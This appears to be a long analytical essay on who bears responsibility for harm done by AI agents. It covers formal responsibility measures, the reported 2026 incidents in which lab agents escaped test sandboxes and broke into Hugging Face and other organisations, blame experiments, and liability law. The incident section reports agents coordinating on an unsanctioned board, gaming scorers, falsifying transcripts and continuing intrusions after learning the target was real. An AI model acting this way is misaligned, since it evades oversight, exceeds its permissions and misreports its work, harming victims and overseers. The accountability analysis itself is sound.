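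Jiang and Naumov's definition requires a guarantee, which is very strict. Suppose any one failure is enough to cause the injury, and only the developer fails. The definition doesn't make the developer responsible, because the university or the chemist might have failed later. Braham and van Hees's condition, that a party could have made its own contribution less likely, gives a more sensible result.

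The definition also makes it easy to close a responsibility gap formally. If an employee must approve the agent's final action and can always block it, he can guarantee that no harm occurs. He is therefore responsible for every bad outcome, and the procedure has no gap. But this result depends on him knowing every earlier choice. If he sees only an identifier, the institution has closed the formal gap by creating a moral crumple zone.

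Jiang and Naumov's main results are about how hard it is to check a procedure. Showing that it has no gaps means showing that, for every bad outcome, some party has an action that works for every later response. This problem is Π<sub>3</sub>-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems of this form. Checking for diffusion is Π<sub>2</sub>-complete, one level lower, and so, surprisingly, is checking for gaps and diffusion together. Nobody knows a fast method for solving all such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

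These results apply to procedures written as compact formulas. A table could instead list every combination of choices, but it would double in length with each additional yes-or-no choice. Ten choices give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly, while 30 give more than a billion. The proofs need only two or three parties, so the difficulty can come from the number of settings each party controls. A laboratory with one agent and a few permissions could check its procedure completely, but a company with thousands of permission settings probably couldn't. Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers can't rely on trying procedures until one works.

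### Duties, luck and fairness

None of these measures depends on whose job it was to prevent the harm. If a safety officer who ignored an alarm and a visitor who walked past it could both have stopped the agent, both would score 1. The injured cleaner could also score 1, since she would not have been hurt if she had stayed at home. An analyst can avoid this result by leaving her choice out of the model, but only because he already believes she had no duty to stay away.

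Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions omit intentions and the merits of the alternatives, both of which matter morally. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their degree of responsibility.

People who behaved equally badly can also get different scores because of luck. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Billy scores 0, although his throw was just as accurate. Similarly, two vendors might leave the same security hole in their tools, and the one whose tool the agent happened to use first would be the only cause of the damage.

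The size of a contribution may make no difference either. Chockler and Halpern describe two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold 999. They give each person a score of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch. They propose giving larger contributions more weight, but this would change the scores only if each load could break the porch alone. The scores would then be 0.9 and 0.1.

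Even an accurate score doesn't determine who should pay. A developer may have earned millions from an agent that the chemist's department required him to use. The cleaner needs compensation whether or not anyone deserves blame. American courts don't always reduce what one wrongdoer owes when another also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, the bottle's owner may be able to recover the full $100 from Suzy.

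## Who answered for the agent break-ins of 2026

The injured cleaner's case is easy to analyse because the example states what each party did. After a real accident, somebody has to find that out, and in 2026 much of the evidence belonged to the companies whose agents had done the damage. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computers of outside organisations while the companies or their contractors were testing how well AI models can hack.

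### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into its production systems during a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could really do. It ran the agents in sandboxes, environments meant to be isolated from the internet.

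The agents had permission to attack the test's targets and install software from an internal server, but not to go online or communicate with one another. OpenAI had connected all of them to the same server, and they used it to do both.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board on that server and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer instead.

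One company ran all seven hundred attackers, on its own models and in its own test, so their number doesn't spread responsibility across more people. Other people contributed less to the break-ins. The server software, made by the company JFrog, had unknown security flaws, and some Hugging Face users had left their login details exposed on the internet. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's own investigators found two flaws in its data-processing software.

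None of these parties knew that OpenAI was running hacking agents next to a weak barrier. OpenAI knew, and its staff had several warnings.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of the board |
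| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
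| 19–20 July | Another alert led them to stolen Hugging Face login details | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Stopping the tests for good at any of the first three points would probably have prevented the July attack. If so, each failure to stop them has a full degree of responsibility, 1, on Chockler and Halpern's measure, even though there were three. The delay may also have shaped the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI trained it while agents could already use a message board and reach the internet.

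Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen login details, and learned that it had already cancelled two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, so it might have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

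### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI's technical report and an independent report by METR and Redwood both came out on 26 August. The independent report is the better source on the agents. For it, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files.

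OpenAI limited the investigation by Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later, after the first three warnings in the table. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes the restricted dates. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Because of these limits, outsiders have examined what the agents did, but the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI.

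OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the independent report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they say this influenced some of their editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

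The investigators also found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, wrongly believing that the scorer would read them. In about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, the agents had succeeded in at least one place, always on a small scale. An investigator who relies on an agent's log therefore has to check that the agent couldn't alter it.

The two reports differ slightly on motive. OpenAI emphasises that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters little to who should answer for the attack, because on both accounts the agents were pursuing a score in a test that OpenAI had set.

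A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in air crash investigations. METR has since asked for something similar. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results.

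### Official inquiries and lawsuits

Voluntary reports explained the break-ins to the public, but they did not provide a forum in Bovens's sense, meaning a body that can question an actor and judge its conduct. Official bodies and a private plaintiff have since tried to provide one.

In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The coalition alleges that the model ran without adequate safeguards or oversight (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

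In September, senators from both parties sent separate queries to OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called it reckless for OpenAI to continue testing after it had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

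A private lawsuit followed by the end of the month. It seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again and asserts that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). At about the same time, news emerged that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI and other developers. California served OpenAI with a subpoena a day later (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

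On 16 November, California became the first state to sue over the attacks. Its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which under California law is a harm affecting a community or a considerable number of people. It rejects the idea of "rogue" systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and too little oversight.

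One of the state's examples is a lapse that came after OpenAI had tightened its security. On 20 September, an agent in a training run allegedly left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had by then improved its ability to detect what its agents were doing faster than its ability to stop them.

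The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state mainly objects to the company withholding details about "the full universe of incidents" and answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The fact that other developers have the same problem doesn't excuse ignoring a warning, though OpenAI may have a fair complaint about who gets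 sued.

California is asking a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found that each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit had committed 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the free model access that the METR and Redwood investigators used. A court could count violations very differently, for example by counting misleading statements, but the testing changes and the loss of profits would probably still matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

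IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on any of these claims. The latest reports, from mid-November, mention no criminal charge, fine or compensation payment over the Hugging Face attack, and no published findings from the federal inquiries. The main consequences so far are ones OpenAI imposed on itself, such as stopping all use and training of the research model on 25 July.

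### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI ran the ExploitGym test itself. In the next group of incidents, an outside contractor, the Israeli security company Irregular, ran the tests, which added another party to blame. Irregular builds simulated networks where AI developers can test their models' hacking skills, and some of those networks were connected to the real internet.

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and suspended its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published an account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

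Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that were affected. Anthropic found them within two days of starting to look, so it could have known about them up to three months earlier. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything either.

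*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which left the machines online while the models had been told they had no internet access. But Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

The words "as if" let Anthropic take on the whole duty to repair the problem without admitting that it deserved all the blame. This is sensible when two parties share a fault, because each can start its own repairs without waiting for the other to accept blame. It doesn't settle who should pay the three organisations if they claim compensation.

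Irregular says it told all four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) in late July. Anthropic says that it notified its evaluation partner, so it's unclear who told whom first. By Irregular's account, neither Meta nor Google had to wait for a victim to complain or an investigator to discover the cause before disclosing its case. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the four developers nevertheless went public separately, over seven weeks. Meta confirmed in early August that Irregular was involved in an incident with one of its models, and Google was the last to disclose, in September.

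Irregular gave its own account in stages:

- On 7 August, a spokesperson told Martin that the known incidents came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but would not say whether the problem had affected other clients.
- On 14 August, the company published a long post-mortem. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that it gave no total for the number of attacks on real systems. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of "marketing spin" that made several break-ins sound like one.
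- On 3 November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* that staff had not set up the isolation as intended because of a misunderstanding, and that the models had not defeated any safeguards.

Lahav accepted fault on the company's behalf, and his explanation of how the models got online is probably right. He didn't say who had created the time pressure. If a manager or a client did, some of the blame could shift to them from the person who made the error, as with the overloaded radiologist. He also said Irregular had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened", but he presumably meant the day somebody noticed it, since Anthropic's first incident was in April.

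A wrong setting also can't explain everything the models did once they were online. In one of the Anthropic cases, the test involved a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems. The Blaze, drawing on Anthropic's account, reports that all four eventually came across evidence that the company was real and continued anyway. Irregular was responsible for isolating the test, but Anthropic had trained the model that continued, so Anthropic's share of the fault doesn't come only from hiring Irregular.

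Irregular can reasonably call this one issue, because one mistake in its test environment may explain every connection. But each break-in had its own victim, who needs to know what the agent saw and changed, and explaining the cause doesn't provide that information.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken in, but an Australian case shows that other victims may depend on the developer to tell them. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. It also refers more generally to attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

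The case concerns a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August and told the Australian government in September. A parliamentary hearing took place in October. These dates are less well documented than those of the Hugging Face attack. It is also unclear what task the agents had, what permissions OpenAI had given them or whose data they reached, so there is little basis for dividing the blame.

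If the dates are right, OpenAI knew about the access for a period when the government responsible for the data did not, so officials couldn't investigate, warn patients or question OpenAI during that time. An explanation months later can still satisfy a parliamentary committee, but it comes too late for anyone who needed to protect their data in June.

### Named companies, unnamed people

In all of these cases, people can name a company to question and sue. This is better than in the attack on Scott Shambaugh, where the agent's owner has never given his name. The Hugging Face attack is also simpler in one respect than the PocketOS deletion, because one company was the developer, the deployer and the user. None of the well-documented break-ins is a good example of a responsibility gap. OpenAI controlled its tests and had received warnings, and Irregular accepts that it set up the isolation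 wrongly.

It is much less clear who inside the companies was responsible. In its account of the missed warnings, OpenAI identifies its employees only by role, as "on-call response staff" or as leaders responsible for incident response. California's suit includes 100 unnamed defendants as placeholders for parties the state may add later. The L'Aquila appeal judges could examine each expert's part separately, as Thompson recommended for officials, but nobody outside OpenAI can yet do this for the advice on 27 June.

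That doesn't mean the on-call employee who gave the advice should take the blame. The employee knew that agents in a hacking test were misusing a server, but may not have known about the incidents in May, and didn't choose to switch off the safeguards. Punishing that person could easily create a moral crumple zone. It is more useful to ask who had the authority to stop the tests, what information reached them, and who decided to resume on 7 July. A court can hold a company fully liable without answering these questions, but an organisation that can't answer them is likely to repeat the mistake.

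The more serious weakness is dependence on the companies' goodwill. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Anthropic looked for its own incidents because a competitor had disclosed one. On 16 September, OpenAI published rules for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency, but it can change those rules.

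Incidents can also come to light without a company's goodwill. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, and a company that attacks a well-defended victim can't count on staying hidden. Legal pressure also seems to have produced information. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told the Attorney General's office that there had been more than 80. On those figures, the public knew about only a third of the incidents, though not all were successful attacks and some may have harmed nobody. The state has the total but, by its account, no detailed description of the unreported incidents.

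## Whom people blame, and what delegation does to them

If a lawsuit over the 2026 break-ins reaches a jury, ordinary people may have to decide who was at fault. Researchers have given people invented cases to try to predict how jurors would judge harm involving AI. Other experiments test whether people behave worse when they delegate to a machine.

### The radiologist who disagreed with the software

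Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested the advisory case first. They had 1,334 members of the public read about a patient or family suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682). They randomly varied what the story said about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

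| What the story said about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct warning from the AI hurt the radiologist's defence in both cases. The defence changed little when the AI made the same error as the radiologist, and the six-point gap in the brain-bleed case could easily be due to chance.

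A warning gives the radiologist a reason to look again, so judging her more harshly after one is reasonable. But the participants may also have overestimated the software. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that once they know it makes mistakes, they sympathise more with a radiologist who disagrees with it.

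His explanation fits the false alarms better than the 1% figure, which describes quite a good record. Participants who read that figure may have reasoned that a scan must be hard to read if such accurate software got it wrong. That could be a mistake, since a program that cleared every scan would also have a 1% error rate if only 1% of scans showed a bleed. The false-alarm figure can mislead too. If half of a program's alarms are false, each alarm still means an even chance of a brain bleed. That is a strong reason to look again, yet participants who knew the figure were more lenient towards a radiologist who had dismissed the alarm.

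The team then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read a version of the brain-bleed story in which the AI's warning was correct. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the warning, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When she read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that 53% is close to the earlier result for a radiologist without AI.

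The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times, and the patient suffered the same harm. Participants may have taken the first reading as a sign of care or independent judgement, but the study didn't test their reasons. It also doesn't show that double reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

Reading every scan twice also takes time that an overloaded radiologist doesn't have, so she may just agree with the software. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI give radiologists an incentive not to disagree at all. Patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety.

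### A dose with and without the software's support

Unlike a warning about a scan, which is either right or wrong, a treatment recommendation may simply differ from standard practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied responses to such recommendations in an experiment with 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and added 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

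In the story, an AI system recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose she received.

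| Participants | Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American laypeople | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American laypeople | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German laypeople | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German laypeople | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

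Among the Americans, doctors scored about 0.4 points higher when the AI agreed with them, whichever dose they gave. A doctor who gave standard care against the AI's advice scored no better than one who gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice. The German physicians gave the AI's support most weight when the dose was nonstandard, though this group was small and came from four university hospitals.

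Tacconelli and colleagues did not test a version of the story without AI, so the gap they found could come from a penalty for disagreeing with the software rather than a reward for agreeing with it. That would reconcile their results with the radiology study, in which the AI's agreement barely helped. The effect is also modest. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally accepted that a careful doctor could have made any of these decisions. The data are from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

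### Blame when the AI acts

In these medical stories, a doctor always made the final decision. Carro and Lagnado (2026) removed that decision in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In five online studies, British and American participants read about Henry Brown, a user whose AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They rated each party separately from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. The table shows the average blame in the main versions of the story, each read by about 50 to 80 participants.

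| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hack | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| The user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| The AI sets the goal and decides to hack | 49 | 73 | Not mentioned |
| The user orders the hack, and the developer ignored a test result | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The user asks for money, and the developer skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
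| The user asks for money, and the story splits the AI into a language model and a tool | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | Not mentioned |

Participants blamed the user 37 points less when the AI chose the method. Carro and Lagnado link this to the AI's autonomy, but the scenario had also changed the user from a criminal who ordered a hack to somebody who made a careless request. When the AI chose the goal as well, blame for the user stayed at about 50, although he had only told the AI about his political plans. Some participants may have picked the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

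In another version, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Brown decided to hack the bank. People blamed him even more heavily than they blamed the AI for the same decision, with scores of 94 and 74 respectively.

When the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, the user's blame rating fell from 50 to 36 and his causality rating fell from 51 to 38. The AI's ratings fell by about five or six points, which was not statistically significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human to the story changes how people judge the first human, but not how they judge the AI.

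The evidence for this contrast is rather weak. The user's scores fell significantly and the AI's didn't, but the difference between the two falls was not significant. The stories also differed in more than the developer, because only the version without one mentioned that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, which mentioned neither the campaign nor a developer, he scored 45 for blame and 42 for causality. His scores in the developer version were only nine points lower for blame and four points lower for causality, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. But the developer version also had Brown go grocery shopping while the AI ran unsupervised, which should have increased his blame and so may have hidden part of the developer's effect.

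If the effect is real, blame diffuses only to a limited extent. The user lost 13 points of blame, but the developer received 82, so total blame rose. When Brown ordered the hack himself, a negligent developer made no difference to his blame. A user with a weak excuse may therefore benefit from blaming the developer, but one who clearly intended the harm probably won't.

The last row of the table is more troubling for accountability. Describing the same AI as a language model that plans and a tool that carries out the plan lowered the user's blame to 28, and no human took on the blame he lost. This fall is larger than the one caused by the developer, even when measured from the score of 45 in the first study. It also fits poorly with the claim that only another human can draw blame away from a human. A defendant's lawyer might help her client by explaining to a jury how many components an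 agent has.

### What a vignette leaves out

The wider evidence on blame is mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the system more than the human, and an agricultural study in which they blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision. Other research, on health care, found that people blamed the human and the system similarly. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scenarios, since drivers, doctors and farmers have different duties even without software.

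Vignettes also remove much of what makes real cases hard. Participants are told for certain that the developer skipped its tests, whereas California and OpenAI are still arguing about what OpenAI's staff knew. Each participant answers alone after reading a few paragraphs, without hearing competing experts, getting instructions from a judge or having to agree on a verdict with other jurors, and nobody pays damages. The results help show which details affect people's judgements, but 73% of participants siding with a patient doesn't mean that she would win 73% of trials.

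All of these stories also end in harm, so they can't show how people would judge a radiologist who rightly ignored a false alarm, or whether anyone would notice her.

### Instructions vague enough to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measures conduct directly, using a simple test of honesty. Participants see ten die rolls in private and earn one cent for each point they report. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time earns 60.

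In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three gave instructions to a machine that reported for them.

| Who reported, and how | What cheating required | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reporting a false number | About 95% |
| A machine following explicit rules | Writing a false rule, such as reporting a two as a six | About 75% |
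| A machine learning from examples | Choosing a set of examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Turning a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants in the three machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of instruction was available, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

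Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen by others, as cheats, which leads many to forgo a small dishonest profit. Somebody who writes a rule to report every two as a six has to spell out the lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets her tell herself that she only set a goal and left the method to the machine. But in a separate check, people generally predicted correctly how a machine trained on each set of examples would behave. At least in that condition, the vague instructions gave participants an excuse even though they could know what they were asking for.

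The theory doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% even under explicit rules, which leave no room for vagueness. The researchers had not expected this drop. The categories are also hard to compare. The dial had seven settings, so if only the accuracy end counted as honest, a participant who chose at random would have been classed as honest about 14% of the time. But the differences remained when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of the categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

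Köbis and colleagues separately tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how most people instruct current AI agents. They asked 390 participants to write instructions for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, a similar share to that with explicit rules, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment on tax, participants told machines to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they told humans to declare.

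The agents differed much more. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though obeying would have earned them money. The machines carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The researchers used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates may not hold today. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. General reminders about honesty worked less well.

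A human assistant can refuse to cheat, so he shares control over the outcome with the person who delegates the task. If an obedient machine replaces him, she becomes the only person who could stop a fraud. This makes her more responsible, although she may feel less responsible if her instructions were vague.

Cheating rates don't measure what people felt. Köbis and colleagues asked exploratory questions about participants' moral emotions, but the answers had no clear interpretation. Even clear answers might be unreliable, as those of Darley and Latané's bystanders were. The die-roll task also ends once the participant gives her instructions. Supervising an agent for an afternoon, with chances to step in, might affect her sense of responsibility differently.

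Köbis and colleagues' results are more worrying alongside Carro and Lagnado's. A user who sets only a goal finds it easier to ask for something dishonest, and observers blame him much less for the result than if he had asked for it explicitly. Both effects give him a reason to keep his instructions vague. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim not to know how a machine will interpret their instructions.

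### Is "diffusion" the word for teams of agents?

A person can also delegate to a team of agents that divide the work among themselves. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares such teams with a single agent running on the same model. *AI Agents Lose Moral Compass*, a newsletter article about this Anthropic research, describes it as a case of diffusion of responsibility.

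Shen and colleagues gave both the same 12 tasks. Ten asked for a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits, in situations where American regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. The other two asked for software, including a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending her home.

In the consultancy teams, agents had roles such as research director or cost analyst and sent one another emails. To make the comparison fairer, the single agent received the same list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them. A language model then graded each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models.

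With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than a single agent on business goals but worse on ethics. The single agent scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from the single agent refusing some tasks, but it was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals. People who graded 74 proposals without knowing their origin also found a gap, though their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model or task would show the same gap. According to Anthropic's own summary, the results of teams and single agents overlapped in the sepsis task.

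Shen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how teams divide the work. An agent that writes one part of the sepsis program may never consider how many sick patients the whole program will send home. They also found that when an agent refused to take part in a proposal, the others stopped emailing it and carried on without it.

"Compartmentalization", a term Shen and colleagues use, describes both processes more accurately than "diffusion of responsibility". Darley and Latané's bystanders all heard the seizure, whereas an agent with a narrow task lacks the relevant information. The agent that refused did respond, but the team worked around it. The failure of some agents to correct others looks more like bystander behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that the number of agents was the reason. A test for diffusion would give every agent the same information about the harm and vary only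 how many other agents it is told could act.

The word also matters because it could lead a manager to place part of the blame on the agents rather than on whoever divided the work so that no agent had to consider the whole result. Whoever divides the work can't rely on adding a reviewer, because simple review steps did not close the gap in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

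## How the law assigns liability for what an agent does

An AI agent owns nothing and cannot be sued, so courts look for a person or company to hold liable for the harm it causes. The law is much less settled on which person or company that should be.

### Software is not a defendant

The best-known case involved a chatbot that only gave advice. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and then applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

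In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its representatives said, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

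The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and other courts don't have to follow its decisions. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that somebody reasonably relied on false information. The cleaner in the laboratory case did not rely on anything the agent said, so she would need a different claim, usually ordinary negligence. Air Canada might have had a defence in its contract with passengers, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant terms, so the decision offers little guidance on disclaimers.

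California has put a similar principle into statute. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives the effective date as 1 January 2026.

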